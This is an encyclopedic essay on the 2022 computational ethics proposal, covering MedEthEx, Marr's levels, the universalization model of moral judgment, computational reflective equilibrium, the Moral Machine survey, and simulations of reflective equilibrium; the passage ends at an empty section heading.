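# Computational ethics: the 2022 proposal to join moral philosophy, moral psychology and AI engineering

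## Machine ethics and the science of moral judgment before 2022

Computational ethics is an approach to studying morality that states moral theories, and theories of how people make moral judgments, as algorithms, which are procedures exact enough for a computer to run. Awad, Levine and colleagues proposed it under that name in *Computational ethics*, a 2022 paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They wanted to help engineers build AI systems that behave ethically and to describe human moral judgment in computational terms. The group of twenty included philosophers, psychologists, computer scientists and economists, and some of its members had worked on parts of the problem since the mid-2000s.

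The proposal joins three fields that are usually separate. Normative ethics, mostly the work of moral philosophers, is the study of what is actually right and wrong. Descriptive ethics, mostly the work of psychologists, is the study of what people believe is right and wrong, and of how they judge and behave. A survey showing that most people approve of a certain lie is a finding in descriptive ethics, but it does not establish whether the lie was wrong. Machine ethics is the study of how to design and implement ethical decision-making in machines. Its researchers have to draw on the other two fields, because a program needs a standard of right action, and that standard has to come from a theory or from people.

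### Top-down, bottom-up and MedEthEx

Engineers can give a machine moral standards top-down, by writing explicit principles into the program, or bottom-up, by supplying examples of human judgment and letting the program learn the pattern. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, traces this division to a 2005 paper by Colin Allen and colleagues. Both approaches have weaknesses, since a top-down designer must first pick the right principles and a bottom-up system has little basis for judging a case that looks nothing like its examples.

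The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson first tried a top-down approach. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes their program Jeremy, which applied Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the most net pleasure. For each person an action would affect, the user estimated how pleasant the effect would be, on a scale from −2 to 2, and how likely it was. Jeremy converted the likelihood to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplied it by the pleasure score, added up the products and recommended the action with the highest total. The calculation was simple, but a theory that only adds up pleasure can permit killing one person to save five, which most ethicists reject.

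The Andersons and their colleague Chris Armen based their medical adviser program, MedEthEx, on the work of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several "prima facie" duties, each of which can give way to a stronger one. Ross left the weighing of duties to intuition, but they wanted the program to learn it from cases.

MedEthEx dealt with a single dilemma, whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a competent adult patient who has refused a treatment she recommended, or accept his decision. The three relevant duties are to prevent harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. The user enters how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, again on a scale from −2 to 2. A decision counts as fully autonomous if the patient understands his situation and is reasonably free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational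 fear. The team trained the program on four cases.

| Case | Harm at stake | Benefit at stake | Fully autonomous refusal? | Ethicists' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic on long-held religious grounds | Severe | Large | Yes | Accept |
| Refuses a drug that would ease viral symptoms, because of a false rumour | None | Some | No | Accept |
| Refuses chemotherapy that would add some months, convinced he has no cancer | Some | Some | No | Try again |
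| Refuses safe surgery on a disfiguring growth, out of depression | None | Large | No | Try again |

For each case, the program subtracted the wrong action's score on each duty from the right action's score. In the antibiotic case, accepting the refusal was right and scored −2, −2 and +2, while trying again scored +2, +2 and −1, so the differences were −4, −4 and +3. A technique called inductive logic programming then searched for logical conditions that fit all four correct answers and none of the same cases with the answers reversed. The resulting rule was to challenge the refusal if it is not fully autonomous and either any harm or a large loss of benefit is at stake. The dilemma has 18 possible cases, given three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy. The rule favors accepting the refusal in eleven of them and trying again in seven.

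This is a real principle that no one had programmed in, but it is a small one. Before the program runs, someone must make the harder moral judgment of whether a refusal comes from depression or settled conviction. MedEthEx helps with that step only through a questionnaire built on ethicists' knowledge. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that such a system can learn only where experts already agree, and they left justice, the fourth duty in the standard textbook of medical ethics, for later work. Not everyone accepted Ross as the starting point. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* defends the view that an artificial agent may have only one duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare, which means securing enough of it but not necessarily the most. Such systems were also hard to compare because machine ethics had no common benchmarks, a problem Stenseke still noted in 2023.

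Dennis (2021) cites the Andersons' later work as a mixture of top-down and bottom-up approaches, and the description also fits MedEthEx. Philosophers supplied the list of duties, and the program learned their relative weights. It contained no account of how the ethicists, or anyone else, arrive at their answers.

### Marr's example

The 2022 proposal drew on the study of vision for an example of what such an account might look like. *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of David Marr's book *Vision* (1982), describes the frustration of brain science in the early 1970s. Physiologists had found single cells that seemed to respond to the sight of a hand, but nobody could use the discovery to program a hand detector. Marr, a neuroscientist, moved to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory because he thought the best way to find out what is difficult about a task is to attempt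 it. Finding the edges of objects in an image had sounded trivial but turned out to be very hard, because many edges that matter leave no clear change of brightness.

Marr's remedy was to treat seeing as information processing that turns light intensities on the retina into a useful description of the scene. He held that fully understanding such a process takes three levels of explanation, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The top level, which he called the computational theory, covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds because addition is the only operation that fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, reordering the goods or splitting them into two piles doesn't change the total, and a refund cancels a purchase. The middle level covers how the machine adds, including a way of writing numbers and a procedure, such as adding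 the last digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware, which differs between a cash register and a child with a pencil even if both follow the same procedure.

Awad and colleagues credit this style of explanation with enabling engineers to build machines that recognize objects and helping psychologists understand human sight more exactly, with ideas passing both ways between the two fields. Awad and colleagues hoped for similar progress and exchange of ideas in ethics.

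The comparison is weakest at Marr's top level, which specifies what the right output is and why. Shoppers agree on what a bill should come to, and anyone can check a description of a room by looking at the room, but people dispute what the right output is in ethics. A second difficulty, which Stenseke points out, is that normative theories blur Marr's top two levels, because a theory of what is good tends to double as a method for doing it. Descriptive ethics avoids the worst of these problems because its correct output is the judgment people actually make.

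### Universalization: a model of one kind of judgment

A computational model of moral judgment is a procedure that takes a description of a case and outputs a judgment, or the probability that a person will make it. Most theories in moral psychology before 2022 were less precise. They predicted that people would condemn an act more often in one situation than in another but, unlike a formula, did not predict how much more often or at what point their judgments would change.

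Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, wrote a formula for the familiar thought "What if everybody did that?" Many people think it wrong to skip voting, although one vote almost never changes a result, no law requires it and the omission disgusts nobody. The researchers explain this by proposing that people universalize, meaning that they imagine what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same, rather than if everyone did it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but becoming a dentist is not wrong, because most people who are free to do so don't want to.

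The model has three steps. Estimate how many people would do the act if they felt free to; call that number n. Estimate the total welfare if all n of them did it, U(n), and compare it with the welfare if nobody did, U(0). Then convert the difference into a probability that a person will find the act acceptable:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ × [U(0) − U(n)] + β))

τ sets how strongly a difference in welfare affects the judgment, and β sets which way people lean when there is hardly any difference. In an invented example, τ is 4, β is −2, and the welfare of a fishing village is 1 while its fish survive and 0 once they die out. If so few people want to use a new hook that the stock would survive, the difference is 0 and the formula gives 0.88. If so many want to use it that the stock would die out, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.12.

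The main experiment used such a story. Twenty vacationers fish in a lake, and a more powerful hook comes on the market. If fewer than three people use it, no harm follows; if more than seven do, the fish population collapses. John wants to use it. Half the participants read that none of the other vacationers was interested in the hook, and the other half read that all of them would like to use it but had decided against it out of concern for the fish. In both versions, John knows that nobody else will use the hook, so his act harms no one, and no rule forbids it. When the others had no interest, 76% of participants found his act acceptable, compared with 44% when interest was high. A person who considered only actual consequences, or only existing rules, would have judged the two versions alike. The percentages pool the fishing story with four similar ones, including stories about gathering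 mushrooms or clams. The researchers excluded 394 of the 1,000 participants for failing control questions, which left about 600.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether participants had read the others' restraint as a sign that the community disapproved. In both versions of the story, all the vacationers would have liked to use the hook but kept to traditional methods out of personal commitment. When the fish would collapse if too many people used the hook, 51% of participants accepted John's act. When no number of hooks could hurt the fish, 93% did. Disapproval by others cannot explain that gap, because it was equal in both versions.

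In a further study, each participant judged John's act at six levels of interest, from none of the others to all 19. Of the participants, 55% found it acceptable every time and 18% unacceptable every time. The other 27% changed their answer with the level of interest, and their approval fell mostly where the model predicts, at the point where enough people were interested to ruin the lake. When the team fitted the formula to these people alone, it fitted better with other participants' estimates of the damage than with an idealized curve. Universalization therefore describes a minority well, in a kind of problem chosen to bring it out, and the researchers did not present it as the main way people judge. A study of children aged four to eleven found a weaker form of the same pattern, and most of the children who heard two versions of a story gave the same answer to both.

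The procedure asks what would happen if everybody did the same thing, but it doesn't specify how to describe that thing, so an engineer who wanted to build it into a machine would have to fill that gap. John's act could be described as "use the new hook", but also as "use the new hook on July 17" or "use the new hook if your name is John". Everybody could follow either of the last two without harm, however many people want the hook. People seem to settle on the sensible description without effort, but the 2020 paper left open how they do it.

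### Reflective equilibrium

The percentages also don't show whether John does wrong. Moral philosophers mostly use a method called reflective equilibrium to get from what people judge to what they should judge, and the 2022 proposal is based on a computational version of it. Nelson Goodman described the basic procedure for logic in the 1950s. People defend a rule of inference by showing that it fits the inferences they accept, and defend an inference by showing that it fits the rules. When the two conflict, they give up whichever they are less willing to keep. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics and named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

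Suppose a doctor believes she should press any patient who refuses life-saving treatment. She then considers a man who refuses antibiotics for religious reasons, and judges that she should leave him alone. She is surer of this judgment than of her principle, so she narrows the principle to patients whose refusal is not fully their own. Next she considers a cancer patient who refuses treatment because he has persuaded himself that he is healthy. Her first reaction is to leave him alone too, but the narrowed principle covers him and she finds the reason behind it convincing, so she changes her judgment. Once her principles and judgments agree, she has reached an equilibrium, though a new case may upset it.

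Anderson and colleagues present MedEthEx's training procedure as an application of Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which both principles and judgments about cases can be revised. But when a new case conflicted with MedEthEx's rule, the procedure revised only the rule and kept the ethicist's answer.

Rawls admitted only considered judgments into the process, meaning those a person makes when she is well informed, calm and without a stake in the result. He excluded judgments made with hesitation. This filter removes some errors, but not all. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, recounted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, people chose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. They preferred the safer programme three to one when its description said that 200 people would be saved, and nearly the reverse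 when it said that 400 would die. The participants could all have been calm, unbiased and sure of their answers, yet at least one of the two patterns of response has to be mistaken.

Partly for this reason, Rawls wanted more than principles that fit a person's judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow form of the method from a wide one. In the narrow form, a person looks for principles that match her initial judgments and smooths out a few irregularities. In the wide form, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, both moral and scientific. The doctor would then have to ask what makes a decision a person's own and what psychologists know about how people make choices when severely ill. If psychologists found that very sick people badly misjudge how they will later feel about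 having survived, she might count fewer refusals as fully autonomous.

Background theories help only if they have some support of their own, so Norman Daniels, who developed the wide form after Rawls, added an independence condition. If the doctor's only reason to accept her theory of autonomy is her judgment about the religious patient, the theory adds no support for that judgment. No one can fully apply the method in its pure form, which requires considering every plausible principle and every relevant argument for it. Rawls settled for comparing his principles of justice with a few familiar alternatives.

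## The 2022 proposal and its relation to machine ethics

The doctor revising her principles works alone, in words, and considers only the few cases that occur to her. Awad and colleagues proposed that researchers do similar work together, writing principles as formulas or code and gathering judgments by survey. They intended this work to serve both of their goals, building ethical AI and explaining human judgment in computational terms.

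Awad and colleagues joined the two goals because each group of researchers has something the other needs. In an epidemic of an unknown disease, for instance, a bottom-up program may have no similar decisions to learn from. Engineers then need the principles people would reason from. Finding those is a job for cognitive scientists, whom Awad and colleagues thought AI ethics had mostly left out. Psychologists benefit too, because a theory must be complete and exact before it can run as a program. In the proposal, "algorithm" means both written rules and systems that keep learning from data.

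### Computational reflective equilibrium

The method starts from the principle that cases alike in the relevant respects should get similar decisions. This consistency is hard to check in a human mind or a large AI system because fixing one inconsistency can create another, there are too many possible inputs to test, and both minds and machines keep learning. Awad and colleagues therefore proposed computational reflective equilibrium (CRE) as a way to find and remove inconsistencies.

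Researchers using CRE compare formalized principles about general types of action with "quantified representative moral intuitions", which are judgments about particular actions collected from representative samples of experts and the public. They make this comparison across a growing stock of test cases, including toy examples, extreme cases, real cases and simulations. Suggested measures include accuracy, bias and the rates of false positives and false negatives.

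The choice of measure can affect which principles a team keeps. Suppose a principle for allocating ventilators agrees with 90% of surveyed judgments, but nearly all the disagreements concern disabled patients. A team that looked only at accuracy might keep the principle, even though it would reject it if it also looked at bias.

When a principle and an intuition conflict, researchers must change or abandon one of them after "collective reflection and cooperative scientific work". Awad and colleagues give no rule for which should yield. Goodman's test is to ask which one a person is less willing to keep, but this is hard to apply here because thousands of survey respondents and a team of researchers have no single degree of willingness. They also use "intuitions" and "considered judgments" interchangeably, although even people in a perfectly representative sample may answer in a hurry rather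 than give a considered judgment.

### Formalize and evaluate

The work has two stages, which researchers repeat. In the "formalize" stage, some researchers restate normative principles in logic or another notation that a computer can handle. Ordinary logic is awkward for this because its conclusions stay proved whatever you learn later, while a duty to keep a promise can lapse when you learn that keeping it would lead to someone's death. Some researchers therefore use non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion.

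Other researchers formalize descriptive ethics by modelling how people make moral judgments. Psychologists disagree about whether these judgments rest on emotion, rules, calculations of benefit, agreement or some mixture. Formal models, such as the universalization formula, make each view easier to test. A third group works on balancing conflicting values, because a working system must specify its tradeoffs. Their tools include voting rules, optimization, and inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what people value from their behavior.

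In the "evaluate" stage, researchers check what machines and people do. They can ask whether a machine decides as people would, or as it should. One method comes from research on discrimination, in which experimenters submit résumés that are identical except for the applicant's gender. Researchers have begun to test hiring algorithms in a similar way, which works even when nobody understands how the algorithm works. Studies of people cover their biases and their behavior around machines, such as whether news feeds spread moral outrage. The checks have to continue after release, because a system that behaved well can go wrong as its surroundings change.

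Awad and colleagues illustrate the cycle with an imagined program for allocating donated kidneys. Patients outnumber donors, and each kidney suits only some patients. A utilitarian would make as many matches as possible, but several sets of matches may reach the maximum, each leaving out different people. The researchers therefore ask the public which features of patients should count, and use the answers as weights to break ties.

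Suppose the resulting algorithm favors patients in better general health, and researchers find, when they run it on patient data, that it puts the poor at a disadvantage because they tend to have more other illnesses. Kidney failure can also impair a person's thinking, so patients who miss out on a transplant may then lose out when they apply for jobs. The team returns to the first stage, adjusts the algorithm to reduce the bias and tries to state the moral consideration it had overlooked. It repeats this process, testing each new version, until the principles fit the measured intuitions. Awad and colleagues assume, but do not show, that the process will eventually produce this fit.

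The example shows why testing is useful, since someone who only read the health rule could easily miss its effect on the poor. But the test shows only a difference between groups of patients. Someone still has to decide whether the difference is unfair, and how much of the benefit of treating healthier patients is worth giving up to reduce it.

### Learning about people by building machines

A second case shows how building a machine could clarify human ethics. A new, life-threatening disease fills the hospitals, and beds, ventilators and staff run short. Under many hospitals' plans, triage officers, who are clinicians not treating any of the patients concerned, choose which patients get these resources. Even detailed policies leave the officers some discretion. The officers may follow principles they are unaware of, disagree with one another, and contradict themselves.

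Researchers could train an algorithm on a record of the officers' decisions and look for factors that influence those decisions but appear in no official policy. Some of these might be sound criteria that the policy should include, and others might be prejudices. Ethicists and clinicians, with input from the public, would have to decide which are which. Programming a triage robot would go further, because its designers would have to choose a specific answer wherever the clinicians had been vague or inconsistent.

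Machine ethicists had long promised this kind of insight, but van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) rejected that claim in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They argued that ethical theories have little to do with how people reason morally, because emotion, evolutionary history and irrelevant details of the situation affect people's judgments. A programmer who builds a theory into a machine therefore learns little about human morality. This is a fair criticism of a program like Jeremy, which only applied Bentham's theory. It is weaker against the triage case, where the researchers start from clinicians' actual decisions and hope to detect irrelevant influences as well. Even so, a factor that predicts those decisions may only correlate with what the clinicians had in mind.

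### When experts and the public disagree

The kidney and triage cases both draw on ethicists and the public, who may want different things. Awad and colleagues call the problem of what to do when they disagree "normative–descriptive alignment". Their main example is the self-driving car.

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed fourteen people, including philosophers, lawyers, engineers, car-company executives and a Catholic bishop, to draw up ethical rules for automated driving. The commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains twenty rules. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, explained the prohibition in an interview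 for the Technical University of Munich, *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. Asked whether a car should hit a child or an older person, he replied that it should not decide by such characteristics, because human dignity is inviolable.

Meanwhile, Edmond Awad and another group of colleagues surveyed the public through an online game, launched in 2016 and described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Players saw a self-driving car that could not avoid killing one of two groups, each of one to five characters, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session had thirteen dilemmas. One was random, and two tested each of six traits: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The game also varied whether the car had to swerve, whether one group was inside it, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Because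 all nine factors varied together, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one averaged over the rest.

The game collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones, so players chose the young about three times in four. Players also strongly preferred to spare people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, and neither preference conflicts with the German rules. They also favored women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in one that included Latin America.

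These numbers are weaker evidence of a clash than they seem. The players were self-selected, not the representative sample that CRE calls for, and Awad, Dsouza and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the answers as the final word on what societies want. The format may matter even more. Players had to choose one of two outcomes, so a player who thought age irrelevant could express that only through some other rule, such as always letting the car drive on. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, by Bigman and Gray, used a revised design and found that people overwhelmingly wanted cars to ignore age, gender and status. If the format can change the result this much, researchers need to settle which format measures the public's view before they revise any principle to fit it.

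The general problem does not depend on this survey, however. Awad and colleagues also cite disagreements between the public and policymakers over who should get vaccines and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. They suggest several responses without choosing among them:

- Researchers could begin with questions on which moral theorists agree, and let public opinion break ties where theorists are divided.
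- Policymakers could count strong public opposition against a policy, even a well-supported one, because it may prove unworkable or have bad side effects.
- Experts could inform the public. Most people don't know how painful and inconvenient dialysis is, and learning about it might bring their views on kidney allocation closer to the experts'.
- Engineers could program a machine with what the public would believe if people were informed, attentive and unbiased. For kidneys, researchers would ask which features should count, learn how much weight people give them, and then correct the weights using experiments on what unbiased participants choose.
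- Engineers could model human judgment as it is and improve the model until it meets normative standards.

These remedies are hard to apply to Rule 9. Facts about dialysis can change people's minds because they are mistaken about them, but someone who would spare the child may have every fact right and care more about the years of life ahead. Correcting for bias helps only if favoring the young is a bias, which is in dispute. The commission's members were experts, but their answer isn't necessarily the normative truth, and other moral theorists might defend the public's view.

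### How the framework differs from machine ethics

Many writers use "computational ethics" as another name for machine ethics. Richter's *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026), for example, treats "computational or machine ethics" as a single field. In the 2022 framework, machine ethics is only one part of computational ethics, and the study of human morality matters just as much. For example, a formula that predicts how people judge a man with a new fishing hook belongs to computational ethics even if no engineer uses it.

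The boundary between computational ethics and machine ethics is not sharp. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who built MedEthEx, are co-authors of the 2022 paper. Some machine ethicists also had scientific aims. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, written with Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), the roboticist Alan Winfield described machine ethics as an attempt to find out whether anyone can model moral behavior computationally, and doubted that it was wise to put moral machines to use. The 2022 paper mainly added a plan for connecting such work with moral psychology and for testing people alongside machines.

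The plan includes a topic its authors call human–machine emergent morality, the behavior that develops when people and machines adapt to each other. A judge who consults an algorithm about bail may follow its advice partly to have something to blame if the decision proves controversial, and lawyers may learn to exploit this habit. Drivers may learn that self-driving cars are cautious and start cutting in front of them. Researchers who tested the judge or the car alone would miss these effects, so the authors recommend simulations and game theory, the mathematical study of how agents respond to one another's choices.

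### Should machines make moral decisions?

Awad and colleagues leave open whether people should hand moral decisions to machines at all. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins had called for a moratorium on the commercial sale of robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills" while academics continued to study them. They objected to artificial moral agents, robots that reason about moral questions without a person's input as they do so.

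They denied that such robots are inevitable. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls, alerts the operator to signs of a heart attack. Lives depend on these alerts, but the operator makes the decision. They also thought that most of what people want from a moral machine is safety, which engineers already provide in other ways. A lawn mower, for example, has a guard over its blades and can protect people without moral reasoning. If a machine is too complex to predict, its owners can restrict where it operates. They also argued that nobody could confirm that machines reason better than people without an agreed moral standard, and that people who left their moral decisions to machines might lose the skill of making them.

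Defenders of moral machines reply that guards and restrictions will not always be enough. Awad and colleagues give the example of care robots, which short-staffed hospitals and nursing homes are likely to adopt. These robots will face tradeoffs between a patient's safety and her autonomy, and a robot that can weigh the two may do less harm. Ben Byford, another contributor to the 2019 responses, points out that in some tasks, such as driving, a person cannot react in time to take over. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan answer the worry about standards by noting that people agree on a good deal within particular fields, as they do on the principles of medical ethics. The Andersons take a middle position. They want machines whose actions matter morally to follow ethical principles, but would keep a human in charge where people disagree about the ethics, and would hold designers and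 builders responsible for what goes wrong.

The two sides disagree less than the word "moratorium" suggests. Both accept machines in places where lives are at stake, and most of the research that Awad and colleagues propose could continue under the ban. The critics are right to ask for a specific need in each case, a requirement that a care robot might meet and a lawn mower would not. But the ban would not cover every machine that affects moral decisions. A kidney-matching program reflects a view about who should come first, even if nobody advertises it as ethical. Richter notes that people now often ask chatbots for moral guidance, though developers did not design them for that.

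### Admitted limits and Richter's objection

Awad and colleagues call their account abstract and preliminary, and say that the practical steps for reaching an equilibrium remain to be determined. They also worry that most of the researchers likely to dominate the field come from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and that their preferred solutions may not represent the rest of the world. This is a serious weakness in CRE, because the researchers choose the test cases and help decide whether to revise a principle or an intuition when the two conflict.

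Another risk is that researchers will neglect values they can't formalize. The authors ask how a computational framework could handle a conflict between the greatest good for everyone and a person's obligations to close relatives if the two have no common measure. Giving each a numerical weight would assume that they have one. In response to the general worry about neglect, the authors say that computational ethics should work with existing research, not replace it. That helps only if the people building a system will wait for and listen to researchers whose conclusions don't fit into the program.

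Richter, a philosopher, makes a more basic objection, calling the attempt to frame ethics in algorithmic terms through reflective equilibrium "misguided" unless it includes a metaethical analysis of the main concepts. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and whether anyone can know them to be true. Richter gives three reasons. First, concepts such as harm depend on background assumptions, so developers who define a harmless AI as one that doesn't seek power may overlook damage to users' mental health. Second, principles conflict. For example, a utilitarian might cut expensive treatment for the elderly to save public money, while a Kantian would object that everyone deserves equal respect. Third, people often reason by analogy, such as when they ask which animals feel pain as humans do, and they must then decide which similarities count.

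The first reason concerns a real gap in CRE. Awad and colleagues mention scientific knowledge when they describe ordinary reflective equilibrium, but their definition of CRE includes only principles and intuitions. It doesn't mention rival theories of harm or fairness, which wide reflective equilibrium would require. The point about analogy also applies, because the demand to treat like cases alike gives little guidance until someone has decided which features are relevant. The point about conflicting principles is less fair to Awad and colleagues, who don't claim that an algorithm can supply the right priorities by itself. They treat balancing values as a separate line of research and suggest using the tools of democratic decision-making where theory gives no clear answer.

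"Misguided" is therefore too strong a word for the 2022 proposal. It sets out a research program, philosophers helped write it, and nothing in it rules out the analysis Richter wants. Richter also sees an advantage in people being able to use reflective equilibrium without first adopting a normative position, and his own map of moral competence is only an outline. His objection is strongest against the engineering goal, because the team with the kidney program needs a defensible account of fairness before it can say that the program has improved. Psychologists can get further without one, because they can test a model of moral judgment by checking whether it predicts what people will say.

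## Whether reflective equilibrium can be computed, 2021 to 2026

Awad and colleagues wanted CRE to produce principles that fit measured intuitions, but gave no algorithm for finding them. An algorithm would need a way to score how well principles and judgments fit together, rules for revising them, and a stopping point. Philosophers have built such algorithms for reflective equilibrium in general. Their models simulate idealized reasoners working on made-up problems and use no survey data, so they don't test CRE itself, but they do show which choices anyone programming it will have to make.

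### Scoring an equilibrium

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a procedure a computer can run. Their imaginary reasoner works with a fixed list of sentences and knows which ones follow from which. Her commitments are the sentences she currently accepts or denies. They may together imply a contradiction, but she never accepts and denies the same sentence. Her theory is a consistent set of sentences, called principles, and its content is everything that follows from them.

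Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, rate the combination of theory and commitments:

- **Account** is how well the theory matches the commitments. Count 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication on which she has no commitment. Divide by the number of sentences on the list, square the result and subtract it from 1.
- **Systematicity** is how much the theory settles with few principles. Take the number of principles minus one, divide by the number of sentences the theory settles, square and subtract from 1. Any theory with a single principle scores 1.
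- **Faithfulness** is how much of her starting point survives. Count 1 for each initial commitment she has dropped or reversed, then divide, square and subtract as for account.

The overall score is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

The reasoner starts with her initial commitments and picks the theory that gives the highest Z. She then keeps that theory and picks the commitments that give the highest Z. She repeats these two steps, breaking ties at random, until neither changes anything. The process always ends, because there are finitely many combinations and Z never falls.

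In the paper's case C there are seven sentences. One can read s1 and s2 as rival principles and s3 to s7 as judgments about five cases. s1 implies s3, s4, s5 and the denial of s6, while s2 implies s5, s6, s7 and the denial of s4. The reasoner starts out accepting all five judgments. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness, and the formulas then give these scores:

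| Step | Principles | Commitments | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a theory | s2, s3 | s3, s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.970 |
| 2. Revise commitments | s2, s3 | s2, s3, s5, s6, s7, not s1, not s4 | 0.987 |
| 3. Revise the theory | s2 | Unchanged | 0.991 |
| 4. Revise commitments | s2 | s2, s5, s6, s7, not s1, not s4 | 0.992 |

At step 1, s2 alone would have scored only 0.952, because it contradicts s4 and leaves s3 unexplained. Squaring makes a second mismatch lower the score more than the first. Once she has reversed her view of s4, leaving one judgment unexplained lowers the score less than a simpler theory raises it, so she drops s3 as a principle. At step 4 she gives it up as a judgment too, although it conflicts with nothing she believes.

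Step 1 involved a tie. The reasoner could equally well have chosen s1 and s7, and the mirror image of the same steps would have led her to s1 alone. She would then accept s4 and deny s6, the reverse of her conclusions in the table. Both end states score 0.992, and nothing in the model ranks one above the other.

Beisbart and colleagues ran two sets of 500 simulations. In the first set, which used random starting commitments and kept the weights the same, 95% of the end points were global optima, meaning no other combination of theory and commitments scored higher. Of those optima, 75% were full equilibria, in which the theory implies all the commitments and nothing else. In the second set, which used random weights and the starting commitments of four worked cases, the figures were 88% and 65%. About 71% of all runs in the first set and 57% in the second therefore reached a full equilibrium.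 Even with seven sentences, repeated revision fairly often fails to end in the fit that Awad and colleagues assume.

The weights matter as much as the procedure. In case C, moving 0.02 of the weight from account to faithfulness would have kept s3. Critics call reflective equilibrium too conservative, and Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weight given to faithfulness, which the philosophical literature has mostly left unspecified. They consider treating certain weights as part of the method, letting them vary with the topic, or leaving them to the reasoner, but do not choose among these options. A team using CRE would have to choose, and its choice would determine how readily a principle can override the public's judgments. The model also treats all commitments as equally firm, so it leaves out Goodman's test of which commitment a person is less willing to keep. Beisbart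 and colleagues say adding degrees of firmness would be straightforward.

The amount of computation required is a further obstacle. The reasoner can accept, deny or leave open each sentence, which gives 2,187 possible sets of commitments for seven sentences and about 3.5 billion for twenty. The procedure as written compares all of them at every revision. Beisbart and colleagues suggest changing at most one commitment at a time, which makes each step fast but may miss better combinations. Researchers would also have to work out beforehand which sentences imply which, since the model does not do this.

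### Ten reasoners, up to ten equilibria

Case C concerns one person. A hospital or government would also want to know whether different people who use the method end up with the same principles. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated ten reasoners working separately. In the simulation, each case is a string of five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 possible cases. A rule has a central case and a tolerance, the largest share of features in which another case may differ from the central one and still fall under the rule. With a tolerance of 0.2, a rule centered on YYYYY covers that case and the five cases that differ from it in one feature.

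Some cases come with an intuition that the reasoner should accept or reject them. She takes the cases one at a time. If a case has no intuition, or the intuition agrees with her rule, she classifies it by the rule. If the intuition conflicts with the rule, she can move the center of the rule, change its tolerance, discard the intuition or postpone the case. She never reopens an earlier verdict, and a postponed case loses its intuition before she returns to it. These simplifications guarantee that every reasoner reaches an equilibrium of her own.

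They rarely reached the same one unless they had a great deal in common:

| What the ten reasoners shared | Different equilibria at the end |
|---|---|
| Little | Close to ten on average |
| Starting rule | Fewer, but rising with the number of intuitions |
| Starting rule and a ranking of which features matter most | Slightly fewer, with much divergence left |
| Starting rule, ranking, way of handling conflicts, number of intuitions and order of cases | Few, with good chances of a single one if reasoners mostly stuck to one way of handling conflicts |

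Intuitions caused divergence because every conflict forces a choice that limits later ones. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried organizing intuitions around one key feature, as if everyone sensed the same necessary condition for an acceptable act. This reduced divergence only when at most about a tenth of the cases had intuitions attached. When the final rules differed, they usually did not overlap substantially.

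The result is awkward for CRE, which relies on a growing stock of test cases and judgments about them, because more moral data could leave careful people further apart. The simulation may exaggerate this danger, since its reasoners never talk to one another and cannot revise an early verdict as people can. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), introducing a collection of papers on reflective equilibrium in the journal *Synthese*, describe a follow-up in which Baumgaertner and Lassiter let reasoners share their verdicts as precedents. Groups that communicated more were more likely to settle on the same principle. In the same collection, Andreas Freivogel reports a large simulation using the Beisbart–Betz–Brun model. Simulated reasoners who started with different views seldom finished with the same one, but their views moved closer together and became less often incompatible.

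A widely acceptable ethical system is therefore unlikely to emerge just because many people reason carefully. CRE partly avoids this problem by pooling people's judgments and having one team revise one set of principles. But two teams with the same survey could still build different systems if they took the cases in a different order or broke a tie differently. A team could at least rerun its procedure with other orders and weights, and report which principles remain. Further agreement probably has to come from discussion and shared rules of procedure, much as courts keep their decisions consistent by following precedent.

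### Bias and rival equilibria

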